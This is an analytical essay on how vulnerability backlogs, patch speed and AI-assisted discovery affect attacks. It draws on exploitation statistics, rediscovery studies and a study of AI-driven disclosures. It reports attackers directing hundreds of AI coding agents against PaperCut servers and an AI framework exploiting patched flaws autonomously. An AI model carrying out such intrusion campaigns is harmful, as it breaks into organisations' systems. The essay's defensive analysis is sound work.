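Two backlogs of the same size can be very different in how much they help an attacker. Sistany approaches this through remediation coverage, the share of known vulnerabilities that the vendor has fixed:

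coverage = vulnerabilities fixed / vulnerabilities identified

Sistany wants vendors to calculate it each time they release a product. A flaw counts as identified once someone has confirmed it, removed duplicates and established that it affects that release. It counts as fixed only if it is gone from the product, so a mitigation isn't enough.

For Anthropic, dividing the 217 fixes in the ledger by all 37,966 suspected flaws gives a coverage of 0.6%, but Sistany would reject that figure because most of the suspected flaws are unconfirmed. Dividing the dashboard's 629 patches by the 5,087 reports gives 12%, which is fairer but still counts unchecked reports in the denominator. A vendor could also improve its coverage by searching less, because flaws it never finds don't count. Sistany therefore wants every figure to come with a description of what the vendor scanned and how, which no vendor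 currently publishes.

Sistany thinks a vendor who fixes 60% of its known flaws usually removes less than 60% of the danger. Vendors tend to start with the fixes that take the least work relative to the flaw's severity, and a fix takes more work when it changes the basic design of a product or affects many of its parts. Flaws of that kind are often useful to attackers for the same reason. If two services trust each other when they shouldn't, for example, everything built on top of them inherits the mistake. By contrast, an outdated component in code that nobody can reach is easy to replace and useless to an attacker.

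Suppose a product has 100 known flaws. Eighty are easy to fix, and the other 20 are design flaws that are each five times as dangerous as an easy one. If each easy flaw counts as one unit of danger, the total is 80 + 20 × 5 = 180 units. A vendor who fixes 60 of the easy flaws has 60% coverage but has removed only a third of the danger.

Sistany offers a counterexample himself. A memory-handling mistake in a parser, the part of a program that interprets incoming data, is usually easy to fix, but attackers value it if they can send the parser their own data. If 20 of the 80 easily fixed flaws were like this and five times as dangerous as the rest, the total danger would be 260 units. A vendor who fixed those 20 first and then 40 ordinary ones would remove 140 units, or 54% of the danger, which is close to its coverage. So Sistany claims only that design flaws are overrepresented among the unfixed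 flaws, and nobody has measured by how much.

Anthropic's list of published CVEs fits the counterexample better than the rule. Most entries are memory errors, many of them in code that reads files or network traffic. But this is partly because of what Anthropic looked for. According to VentureBeat, the company concentrated on memory errors in an earlier search because they are the easiest to confirm. Design flaws may be missing because Anthropic rarely looked for them. If so, the list is weak evidence of which flaws maintainers leave until last.

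A backlog is also dangerous because an attacker who obtained a vendor's internal list of confirmed, reproducible and unfixed flaws would be spared most of the work of finding them. Sistany points out that companies often keep such lists in the same system as their ordinary bug reports, with the same access rights. Delay also makes repairs more expensive, because once a product is on sale, the vendor has to deal with older versions and customers' upgrades.

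A fix that takes little work can also go unreleased for a long time. The Brotli flaw was the type in Sistany's counterexample, but its finished fix went unreleased for about eight months.

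## When attackers arrive, and how long machines stay open to them

An unfixed flaw does harm only if an attacker reaches the machine before its owner closes it. For any one machine,

exploitable window = c − e, or zero if c comes first

Here e is the first day attackers could use the flaw, and c is the day the owner installed the patch or put a working mitigation in place. Machines running the same software share roughly the same e, but each has its own c, so the same flaw can be open for an afternoon on one server and for two years on another.

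Outsiders rarely know e, so they use the date of the first recorded attack instead. The time to exploit is the number of days from the flaw's disclosure, or from the release of its patch, to that date. It is negative if the attack came first. New evidence can only make the first recorded attack earlier, and Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its numbers may change as people discover past incidents.

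According to Qualys, exploits for the WinRAR flaw were circulating 110 days before it was disclosed. The average organisation then took another 137 days to patch, leaving it exposed for 247 days in total. Faster patching could have shortened only the last 137 days, because owners did not know about the flaw before disclosure.

### How disclosure saves attackers work

An advisory and its patch show attackers roughly where the flaw is, so they don't have to search the whole program. They still have to build a working exploit and find vulnerable machines.

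AI makes this remaining work easier. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) suggested in September that attackers might now find it more efficient to have AI tools analyse patches, announcements and demonstration code than to look for new zero-days. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that by November, Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant had found an AI framework that exploited already-patched flaws without human input.

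Lower costs may also change which flaws attackers exploit. Recorded Future's *AI Hype vs. Reality* says attackers choose the few flaws that offer the best combination of reach, reliability and return. Suppose an exploit takes $20,000 of skilled labour to build but would earn an attacker only $10,000, because few organisations use the product. Nobody would build it at that cost. If AI cuts the labour to $1,000, the flaw becomes worth attacking, and owners of little-used software lose some of their protection. Recorded Future cautions that AI's precise effect on the speed of attacks is hard to measure.

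An AI research agent called Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software that became public in February 2026. Google saw one group of attackers using it within four days of disclosure and five more within seven, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Skilled people could already build an exploit in days, so the case is weak evidence that AI sped up the attacks. But an owner who took nine days to patch, the median for closed instances in the Qualys data, would have been exposed to all six groups.

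### What "minus seven days" means

Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual review of intrusions, provides the most quoted figure on the speed of attackers. It estimates that the mean time to exploit was minus seven days in 2025, meaning that attackers began, on average, a week before there was a patch. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Qualys cites the 2025 figure as evidence that the race to patch first is over.

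The average time to exploit covers only flaws that attackers used. Most flaws are never attacked, so very few new patches arrive a week too late.

The figure is also a mean, so a few very early attacks can lower it a lot. Suppose attackers first exploit nine flaws five days after each is patched, and a tenth 115 days before its patch. The mean is then minus seven days, even though the patch came first for nine of the ten flaws.

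Real data include attacks this early. Among the 52 KEV flaws for which Qualys had full attack histories, attackers first used one Windows flaw 182 days before disclosure, the WinRAR flaw 110 days before, two related Microsoft Exchange flaws 85 days before, and a Fortinet firewall flaw 60 days before. If attackers had first used those five on the day of disclosure, the mean for all 52 would be ten days higher.

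Very late cases pull a mean upward. In Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, the latest median time until CISA adds a flaw to the KEV catalogue is five days, while the mean is 28.5 days.

The result also depends on which attacks an organisation sees. VulnCheck found that attackers had used nearly 29% of its known exploited vulnerabilities for 2025 on or before the day of CVE publication, according to Recorded Future. Google counted 127 exploited flaws in 2025 and about eight zero-days a month, which would make roughly three quarters of them zero-days. Google measures from patch release and VulnCheck from CVE publication, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. VulnCheck counts several times as many exploited flaws as Google does, and attackers seem to have started using most of the additional ones after disclosure. The mean time from CVE publication to first known attack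 could well be positive across VulnCheck's list.

When an attack comes before a fix is available, faster patching can't prevent it. But patching can still protect owners from later attackers, which matters because attacks on a flaw can multiply after disclosure.

The same distinction weakens another of Qualys's figures. For 46 of the 52 flaws (88%), the average organisation took longer to patch than attackers took to exploit. But attackers had used 26 of the flaws before disclosure and three more on the day of disclosure, so owners could not reasonably have patched those 29 in time. Of the remaining 23, the average organisation was too slow for 17 and fast enough for six. That is still a poor record, but one that better patching could improve.

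For an owner deciding how quickly to act, the share of exploitation that starts within a given time is more useful than the mean time to exploitation. In Rapid7's data for the third quarter of 2026, 71% of exploitation started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

### How many flaws attackers use

Google's September study covers January 2025 to August 2026, so it includes the first months of the surge in disclosures. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers used 141 of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 of those disclosed in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from about 10.6 to 17.6, or 67%. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) puts the growth at almost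 100%, perhaps because it compares the same months of each year.

Google attributes most of the growth in exploited flaws to n-days, which fits the idea that AI helps attackers use published fixes. Zero-days also rose, from an average of eight a month to 11. If these are counted among the same exploited flaws, n-days rose from about 2.6 a month to 6.6 and account for four of the seven additional flaws a month, a narrow majority. Google's separate count of 90 zero-days for 2025 would make the split about even. On either count, though, the number of n-days exploited each month more than doubled.

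The flaws attackers used also became more dangerous. Google rates a flaw "high risk" if an attacker can use it to do notable damage, usually reliably, without having to overcome a major obstacle. Attackers used 28 such flaws in 2025 (22% of all exploited flaws) and 75 in the first eight months of 2026 (53%).

As a share of everything disclosed, the number of exploited flaws hardly moved.

| Source | Flaws disclosed in | Attackers used | Share of disclosures |
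|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2025 | 127 | roughly 0.25% |
| Google | January to August 2026 | 141 | 0.23% |
| Recorded Future | 2025 | 446 | about 0.9% |
| VulnCheck | 2025 | 422 | about 1% |

Loupia reported in November that the share of disclosed flaws VulnCheck counts as exploited had stayed near 1.4% as disclosures surged. The firms' figures differ because each firm sees different attacks and has its own standard of proof, so comparing one firm's 2025 figure with another's for 2026 would be meaningless. Each firm's own share has been fairly stable. Google's 0.23% will probably rise somewhat, since attackers had had only a few weeks to use the flaws disclosed in August.

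If the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays the same, the number they exploit still rises as the total grows. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit 700 of 50,000 flaws and 1,400 of 100,000. An owner's urgent work depends on the number of exploited flaws rather than the share.

The share might not stay stable, because the flaws AI finds seem more useful to attackers. Half of those Google identified as likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks this mostly reflects where researchers point their AI tools. Its sample is also incomplete, since CVE records have no standard label for AI discoveries and cloud companies often fix such flaws without requesting a CVE.

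### Counting open machines

How much an early attack matters depends on how many machines are still open and how quickly the attacker can reach them. The Qualys curve for critical KEV flaws shows that, of every 100 affected machines, about 85 were open on the day CISA listed the flaw, 63 after a week, 33 after three weeks and 12 after 90 days.

A machine that stays open for one day contributes one open machine-day. If the number of open machines falls at a constant rate between those dates, the total is easy to work out.

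| Period | Average number open | Days | Open machine-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 to day 7 | 74 | 7 | 518 |
| Day 7 to day 21 | 48 | 14 | 672 |
| Day 21 to day 90 | 22.5 | 69 | 1,553 |

The 100 machines accumulate about 2,740 open machine-days, 57% of them after day 21. Closures are probably faster at the start of each period than at the end, but this changes the result little. If a constant proportion of the open machines closed each day within each period, the total would be about 2,600, with 55% after day 21.

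Machine-days are a good measure of risk when attackers are slow. Suppose attackers come across machines at random, so that each open machine has a 0.1% chance of being broken into on any day. If the exploit exists from day 7, attackers will have broken into about 2.2 of the 100 machines by day 90. If it exists from day 0, they will have broken into about 2.7. Having the exploit a week earlier gives attackers 23% more usable machine-days, and the number of victims rises in proportion.

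A fast attacker who can reach every open machine in a single sweep gains much more from starting early. A sweep on day 0 hits 85 machines, 35% more than the 63 hit by a sweep on day 7. How long each machine would have stayed open after the sweep doesn't affect the number of victims.

Owners would therefore choose different improvements depending on which attacker they expect.

| Change | Open machine-days | Victims of a sweep on day 7 |
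|---|---|---|
| None | about 2,740 | 63 |
| 20 more machines closed by day 7, later shares unchanged | about 2,530 | 43 |
| The last 12 machines closed by day 90 | about 2,330 | 63 |

Closing the last 12 machines removes twice as much exposure to slow attackers as patching 20 machines sooner, but it does nothing against an early sweep. The first few weeks matter most against fast attackers.

These totals also understate the tail because they stop at day 90. If the last 12 machines all stayed open for the rest of the year, they would add another 3,300 machine-days, more than all 100 machines accumulated in the first 90 days.

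The calculation also leaves out exposure before day 0. CISA lists a flaw only after someone has used it in an attack, so the real window usually opens earlier. If attacks began a week before listing, at least 85 machines were open throughout that week, which adds at least 595 machine-days.

### PaperCut

A campaign against PaperCut's print management software in September 2026 was almost a single sweep. Many schools run the software on their own servers. The company published its advisory on Thursday 27 August. SC Media, a trade publication, reported that the patches were emergency fixes for flaws that attackers were already using.

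GreyNoise followed a different attacker, probably a Russian speaker, who began working on the flaws on Monday 31 August. The attacker directed hundreds of AI agents running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek inside Codex, OpenAI's program for coding agents. The security firm Blackpoint Cyber recovered some of the attacker's files, and the earliest activity in them dates from the same day (*Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*).

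The attacker first broke into a real organisation, in Australia, less than four hours after the work began. The full campaign started the next morning and reached 11 organisations in its first 26 seconds and 78 in its first hour. By the afternoon of 2 September, about 31 hours after the campaign started, the attacker had broken into at least 440 PaperCut systems at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Of these systems, 204 were in education, probably because so many schools use PaperCut.

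These victims would have been safe from this attacker if they had patched their servers by Monday afternoon. They had about five days, including a weekend, between the advisory and the main campaign, but most owners take much longer than that. If owners had followed the critical-KEV curve from the day of the advisory, about 69% of machines would still have been open on day 5. An organisation that took two weeks to patch would have been as exposed to this campaign as one that never patched.

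Installing the patch on 27 August or 3 September would not have helped owners whose systems had already been broken into, because a patch removes the flaw but not an intruder. This attacker had collected login credentials from 280 of the 440 systems, so an owner who patched late would also have had to look for signs of entry and replace passwords.

Other defences made some difference. In at least one case, a web application firewall, which filters out malicious requests before they reach a server, stopped the attack on a system that the attacker believed was vulnerable. The attacker gained full control of the Windows network at only 12 organisations, but GreyNoise says the attacker had not yet followed up on many of the other break-ins. Where the attacker gained full control, doing so took between five and 144 minutes.

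### PHP

Owners had far less time in the PHP case. About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026, two flaws in it, together known as PHP2Shell, turned out to let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The details leaked before the PHP project released corrected versions on 21 October. The Brotli fixes for Node.js came out the same day, so many people who run web servers had two emergencies at once.

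Attackers began before the patch was released. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post in which Amazon dated one attempt to 17 October, four days before the patch. Amazon recorded it on MadPot, its network of decoy servers for attracting attacks, so this attempt had no real victim. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026) reports that OffSeq's smaller set of decoys received a first suspicious request about 16 hours before the patch. The time to exploit is therefore minus four days in Amazon's data and about minus two thirds of a day in OffSeq's, though someone may yet find an earlier attack.

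Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that widespread activity began shortly after the release. Attempts had reached the millions by the next day, according to Riley (2026) in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*.

| | PaperCut | PHP |
|---|---|---|
| First known attack | Before 27 August | 17 October |
| Patch released | 27 August | 21 October |
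| Attacks on a large scale | From 1 September | From 21 or 22 October |
| Time to patch before the large-scale attacks | About five days | Less than a day |

The number of attempted attacks is a poor measure of harm. Only nine addresses sent requests to OffSeq's decoys in the first 48 hours, and one of them sent 269, so millions of requests could come from a modest number of senders. Some senders were probably researchers looking for vulnerable servers. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reported large-scale evidence of exploitation on 22 October, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found that the feared wave of successful attacks had not appeared. This may be partly because owners installed fixes. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) reported that the flaws prompted mass patching worldwide.

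No owner could have installed a patch in time for the attempt of 17 October. Patching within hours of the release would have helped against the attacks that followed, but owners who took a week would have been too late for the first wave. The only reliable alternative for owners who could not patch at once was to take the website offline, and some did. Others changed settings to make the attack harder, but a PHP developer warned that only an update would remove the danger.

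Many servers also ran versions of PHP that were too old for a quick update. The flaws affected versions back to 5.4, but the project released ready-to-install fixes only for the 8.2 to 8.5 lines. For three older lines, fixes were available only as source code that someone had to build and test. Everyone else had to upgrade to a newer version first, which may have required rewriting parts of their websites. Acting with more urgency in October would have saved these owners little time, because they needed an upgrade they had put off for years.

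In the most serious known cases, attackers linked to China used the PHP flaws against targets in four countries, then compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network with ties to the US government (Corvin, 2026, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*). The owner of a firewall usually has to wait for the manufacturer to update the PHP inside it, as with other bundled software. Until then, the owner can only restrict who can reach the device.

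## Whether finding more flaws leads to fewer or more attacks

Whether finding more flaws leads to fewer attacks depends on how often attackers would have found the same flaws anyway and how many disclosed flaws they use.

### Rescorla's argument

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), the security specialist Eric Rescorla compared two ways a flaw can become public. In one, an honest researcher finds it first and the vendor releases a patch. Attackers then break into machines whose owners haven't installed the patch, and these break-ins cost the victims C_pub in total. In the other, an attacker finds the flaw first and secretly uses it with a few associates, which costs the victims C_priv. Eventually someone notices, the vendor releases a patch, and the public attacks follow as before, so the total cost is C_priv + C_pub.

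A researcher who has just found a flaw can disclose it and accept a cost of C_pub. If she keeps quiet, the flaw does no harm unless an attacker finds it too, which has a probability of p_r. Disclosure lowers the expected cost only if

p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

p_r has to be above 50% if secret attacks do as much damage as public ones, and above 80% if they do a quarter as much. Rescorla thought secret attacks would usually do less damage, because fewer people can carry them out and using a flaw heavily attracts attention.

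Slow installation is central to this argument. Owners take months to install patches, which makes C_pub large. Rescorla noted that disclosure would look better if more owners used automatic patching, and looks worse when attackers quickly turn patches into malware.

To estimate p_r, the chance that someone else will rediscover a given flaw, Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order. That chance then depends on how quickly the supply of flaws is running out. He looked for a decline in the rate of discovery in ICAT, a US government index of known flaws. The rate did not fall significantly as Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 aged. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. His highest estimate of depletion, from a method he knew exaggerated it, gave flaws a half-life of about 2.5 years, which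 means people find about 24% of the remaining flaws each year. If the supply isn't shrinking at all, p_r is close to zero and nearly every disclosure adds attacks.

Rescorla also argued that disclosure could be harmful even if attackers eventually found every flaw, because people generally prefer a loss in several years to the same loss today. If future losses count for 3% less with each year of delay, disclosure is justified only if a flaw found first by an attacker would do 12% more damage than one found first by a researcher. At 12% a year, it would have to do about 50% more.

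His data were too noisy to rule out a decline, so he did not claim to have proved that finding flaws is useless. He also limited his argument to the routine publication of new examples of familiar mistakes, and wrote that research into automatic discovery might well be worthwhile. He thought vendors of closed software might avoid the problem by including fixes in ordinary updates without announcing them, but this is less effective now that AI tools can analyse patches.

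In a 2004 mailing-list discussion of the paper, one critic objected that Rescorla had assumed secret attacks would be small and manual. The critic argued that every machine would be vulnerable to a worm that used a flaw nobody else knew about, with no workaround published, and that such a worm could do more damage than those that struck after a patch was out. Others doubted that people find flaws in random order. Christopher Cramer, a security officer at Duke University, pointed out that when a new type of mistake becomes known, honest researchers and attackers both search for more examples of it. Thor Lancelot Simon wrote that, in his experience, other people were likely to find the bugs he found. Rescorla replied that how often this happens was an open question that had not been studied enough.

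### How often a second party finds the same flaw

*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), by Andy Ozment, then at the University of Cambridge, provided some of the first data on how often different people find the same flaw. Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 credited people with reporting 182 flaws. Ozment confirmed, from public reports or by writing to the finders, that 14 of these (7.7%) had each been found independently by two or three people. He could count only rediscoveries made before the patch came out, because people have little reason to report a flaw that the vendor has already fixed.

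Ozment also tested whether the supply of flaws runs out. He traced 39 flaws in OpenBSD 2.2 through the project's source code history to find out when each had entered the code and when developers had fixed it. Two of the statistical models he tried fitted the data well. They implied that people had found most of the flaws within 30 months, leaving about four in one model and 11 in the other. A larger study with Stuart Schechter in 2006 also found that reports of flaws in the old code became less frequent, though the decline began later and was slower. These results show that the number of undiscovered flaws can fall, but OpenBSD's developers make a point of searching their own code, so the results are weak evidence about less carefully maintained software.

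*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) covered a much larger set of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity. It counted 340 of them (12.7%) as rediscovered because at least two different parties had reported them. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the research organisation RAND, found a much lower rate in a private group's collection of exploits for flaws that vendors didn't know about. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the chance that someone else independently discovered one of these flaws within a year was 5.7%.

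| Study | Flaws | Time allowed for a second finding | Found again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 in Microsoft products | Until the patch | 7.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | 1,798 in Chrome | Until the flaw became public | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | 472 in Firefox | Until the flaw became public | 14.0% |
| Herr and colleagues | 352 in Android | Until the flaw became public | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues | 57 in OpenSSL | Until the flaw became public | 3.5% |
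| Ablon and Bogart | A private group's exploits | 90 days | Under 1% |
| Ablon and Bogart | A private group's exploits | One year | 5.7% |

In the slides for *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Ablon warns that the rediscovery rate can change considerably with the length of time examined. Over the full period of the RAND data, 40% of the flaws became public. But a longer period can't explain why the rates for Chrome and Android were higher than RAND's, because 6.9% of the Chrome flaws and 13.9% of the Android flaws had a second finder within one month.

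The kind of flaw probably matters more. Many people search Chrome and Android for flaws to earn bounties, and many of them will find the same easy ones. A group that collects exploits for its own use has reason to prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find. Figures from the bounty company Bugcrowd, cited by Herr and colleagues, fit this explanation. The most severe flaws had a second finder 16.9% of the time, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two levels of severity.

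Record-keeping also affects measured rediscovery rates. OpenSSL's records credit one finder for Heartbleed, although two parties found it independently within days of each other, so a count based on those records would miss the rediscovery. Herr and colleagues overcounted rediscoveries and had to lower their rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points, partly because they had included duplicates generated by Google's testing system.

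None of these rates measures how often attackers find a flaw that a defender has found. Most of the second finders in the Microsoft and browser data were honest, since they reported the flaw. If another honest researcher was about to report a flaw, the vendor would soon have fixed it anyway, and the first report achieved less than it seemed to, as Sistany points out. The RAND study has the opposite problem. It could count a rediscovery only if the flaw became public, so it would miss a second attacker who found the flaw and kept quiet.

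The one sample of flaws that real attackers held is small. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Herr and colleagues note that someone else had already used one of the five serious flaws in the leak, and the vendor had patched it. That would be a rediscovery rate of 20%, but five flaws are far too few to rely on, and nobody outside the agency knows how they compare with the rest of its collection.

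### Whether AI makes rediscovery more common

Attackers who use AI should rediscover more of the flaws that defenders find, because they find more flaws overall. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and attackers find 50 of them a year at random. If a defender has just found a flaw, the attackers have a 5% chance of finding it too that year. If AI lets them find 250 a year, the chance rises to 25%, even if the two sides search in different ways.

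The overlap would grow further if attackers and defenders used similar tools. If both sides' models can find only 200 of the 1,000 flaws, attackers who find 50 of them will already have a quarter of what defenders find. Ozment listed similar tools as an obvious cause of rediscovery. Herr and colleagues argued that malicious groups are more likely to use a tool when it is widely available.

The increase could be largest in obscure software. Sistany cites Adam Chlipala's argument that most programs were safe mainly because experts who could break them had more profitable things to do. Cheap AI searches remove that protection, so attackers may start finding flaws in programs they used to ignore.

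Nobody has measured the overlap between the flaws that defenders' and attackers' models find, and Anthropic has reported growing rediscovery without giving figures. If the number of flaws that models can find is very large, as the Arizona team's results on the Linux kernel suggest, two separate searches could still overlap very little.

If attackers became more likely to rediscover flaws that defenders can find, the case for finding and fixing those flaws would be stronger, because leaving them alone would be more dangerous. But AI also helps attackers exploit flaws that vendors have disclosed, which makes it riskier to install fixes slowly. The net effect depends on whether rediscovery or the exploitation of disclosed flaws grows faster.

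### A break-even test

Rescorla's condition treats the cost of public attacks as something that every disclosure brings. In practice attackers ignore most disclosed flaws, so it helps to include that probability separately. Disclosure reduces harm if

p × (harm from secret use) > q × (harm during slow installation)

Here p is the chance that attackers would have found the flaw, and q is the chance that they use it once it is disclosed.

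Suppose 100 machines have the flaw. If attackers find it in secret, no patch exists and they can break into all 100. If the vendor discloses it and attackers strike a week later, 63 machines are still open, going by the Qualys curve for critical flaws in the KEV catalogue. If p, the chance that attackers find the flaw in secret, is 5%, secrecy exposes five machines on average. Disclosure exposes 63 × q, where q is the chance that attackers use a disclosed flaw. The two are equal when q is 5/63, or about 8%, so disclosure is the better choice if attackers use a smaller share of disclosed flaws than that.

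| Chance attackers would have found the flaw | Break-even q if 63 machines are open | Break-even q if 33 machines are open |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 3% |
| 5% | 8% | 15% |
| 12.7% | 20% | 38% |
| 21.9% | 35% | 66% |

The last column covers the case where owners have reached the three-week point on the same curve before attackers strike. Faster installation roughly doubles the break-even q, so disclosure remains worthwhile even when attackers use many more of the flaws they read about.

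The actual q seems to be much lower than 8%. Mosk followed 9,246 flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 in the products of firms that later joined Glasswing. By late October 2026 attackers had used 2.4% of them. More than half of those were already under attack when they were published, so attackers started using only about 1% of the 9,246 after disclosure. On these numbers, the benefits of disclosure easily outweigh the harm.

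That result depends on attackers using every undisclosed flaw they find. They ignore most published flaws, and they would probably ignore many of their own discoveries for the same reasons. If they used only one in 20, the expected number of machines broken into under secrecy would be 0.25, and the break-even q would fall to 0.4%. Disclosure would then do more harm than good at a q of 1%. Attackers may also use a secret flaw sparingly to avoid detection. If they broke into only ten of the 100 machines, the break-even q would be 0.8%, also just below the observed rate.

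Other changes favour disclosure. A 5% chance of rediscovery each year compounds to about 40% over ten years, and code often stays in use that long. With a 40% chance of rediscovery, the break-even q is 64%.

So plausible inputs can support either answer. The test shows which quantities matter, but better guesses about p are less useful than direct evidence on whether attacks rose after a large increase in disclosures.

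### What happened at the Glasswing firms

Mosk's study, published in November 2026, is the most careful attempt so far to obtain that evidence. It compares 13 firms that received Claude Mythos Preview (the 12 launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. The main data cover the six months before the April launch and the six months after it.

The method, known as difference-in-differences, subtracts the growth in disclosures at the firms without access from the growth at the firms with it. It treats the difference as the model's effect, assuming that disclosures in both groups would otherwise have grown at the same proportional rate. As a check, Mosk pretended the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect. A second comparison uses 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel. It stops in May 2026 because some of these firms may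 have gained access to the model in June.

Disclosures at the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more flaws per firm each month from a starting point of 29. This estimate gives each firm's proportional growth the same weight, so it understates how many more flaws owners had to deal with. The simple average per firm rose from 29 flaws a month to 116, largely because of Microsoft and Google.

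The estimated increase depends on which firms the Glasswing firms are compared with. It is about 90% against the 27 best-known Chinese technology firms. Against the 26 large non-Chinese firms it is about 40%, but that estimate is less certain and covers only the first two months. The Glasswing firms could also use an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, from February. When Mosk separated the two models' effects, the increase from Mythos Preview was about 60%. The rise is substantial in every estimate, but the 120% figure shouldn't be taken as exact.

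Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their previous level, and disclosures of flaws that an attacker could use over a network without logging in roughly doubled. Flaws that can be found only by understanding what the software is supposed to do, such as a missing permission check, increased about as much as memory errors, which AI tools can easily confirm by crashing a program.

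The firms also don't seem to have been clearing a backlog of old reports. An organisation reserves a CVE number when it accepts or confirms a flaw, and publishes the record later. Clearing a backlog would have lengthened the median time between these steps, but it fell from 75 days to 22.

The finding that Glasswing vendors fixed flaws reported by outsiders about as fast as before is based on records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors. Mosk also checked Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and SUSE, which distribute versions of Linux along with other people's software. Their security teams had no access to the model, but their median time to ship a fix for a Glasswing flaw stayed at one day. The data rule out a fall of more than about 11 percentage points in the share fixed within 90 days. Both measures leave out flaws that are still secret.

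After the launch, outside researchers changed where they searched. Those who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. This would be expected if the Glasswing firms' own teams were now finding the same flaws first, though some of the decline may have started before the launch. Newcomers more than replaced the researchers who left, and outside reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled overall, so there is no sign yet that those firms' code is running out of flaws. The owners of other firms' products have more patches to install because researchers moved to those products.

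### Whether attackers used the additional flaws

Mosk used CISA's KEV catalogue and a larger one kept by VulnCheck to date attacks, then counted how many flaws attackers had exploited within one, two or three months of publication.

| Outcome for Glasswing firms' flaws | Compared with | Before the launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share exploited within a month | Chinese firms | 1.4% | Fell by about two thirds |
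| Share already exploited when published | Chinese firms | 1.2% | Fell by about 70% |
| Share exploited within three months | 26 large firms | 1.9% | Fell by about two thirds |
| Number exploited within three months | 26 large firms | About 6.5 a month | No detectable change |
| Share with public exploit code within three months | 26 large firms | 3.1% | No detectable change |

Most of the fall in the exploited share probably comes from dilution rather than from Glasswing preventing attacks. Suppose a firm publishes 1,000 flaws and attackers use 14 of them, or 1.4%. The firm then finds another 1,200 with AI, and attackers use none of these. If they still use the original 14, the share falls by more than half, to 14 out of 2,200, or 0.6%, even though Glasswing has prevented no attacks. A 120% increase in disclosures could therefore account for most of the measured fall.

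Dilution affects zero-days especially strongly. Vendors often learn about a zero-day because someone has detected an attack. When a model finds a flaw by reading code, usually nobody is exploiting it yet, so adding thousands of such flaws lowers the share of zero-days almost automatically.

The number of exploited flaws did not measurably fall after Glasswing launched, although it should have fallen if Glasswing had prevented attacks. A preventive effect could still appear later. Attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the launch, so fixing new flaws could not have stopped them. The Glasswing firms together also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to distinguish from chance within half a year.

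The unchanged number of exploited flaws is better evidence of whether disclosure caused attacks. Disclosures rose by at least two thirds in this comparison. If the additional flaws had attracted attackers as much as the old ones, the number exploited should have risen roughly in proportion, from 6.5 a month to about 11. Mosk's standard errors imply a 95% range from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of about 40%, or at most about nine a month. So attackers probably did not use the new flaws as often as the old ones.

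This isn't because the new flaws looked harmless. FIRST's Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates each flaw's chance of exploitation in the next 30 days. The average score for the Glasswing firms' flaws did not change detectably, although early scores depend heavily on a flaw's type and on whether exploit code exists. Attackers also had more published exploit code to copy than before.

Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws that promise the best return. Pesoli and colleagues write that attackers can also switch to other ways in. In Verizon's 2025 report, 20% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, 22% with misused passwords or other credentials, and 16% with phishing. A criminal group that already has more stolen passwords than it can use gains little from another thousand flaws. But if limited capacity is what holds attackers back, they could carry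 out more attacks as AI does more of their work.

### How far the results can be trusted

The exploitation results are based on few events. In the main window, attackers used 59 of the Glasswing firms' flaws within three months of publication, but only eight of the Chinese firms'. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products also takes longer to appear, with a median of 175 days after publication, compared with zero for the Glasswing firms. Mosk therefore added the 26 large firms, whose exploited flaws are discovered about as quickly as the Glasswing firms'.

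Compared with the Chinese firms, the fall in the exploited share is statistically significant after one month but not after three, while compared with the large firms it is significant after three months but not after one. Only 13 firms received the model, so the usual statistical tests may also overstate the precision of the estimates. Mosk calls the decline suggestive rather than established.

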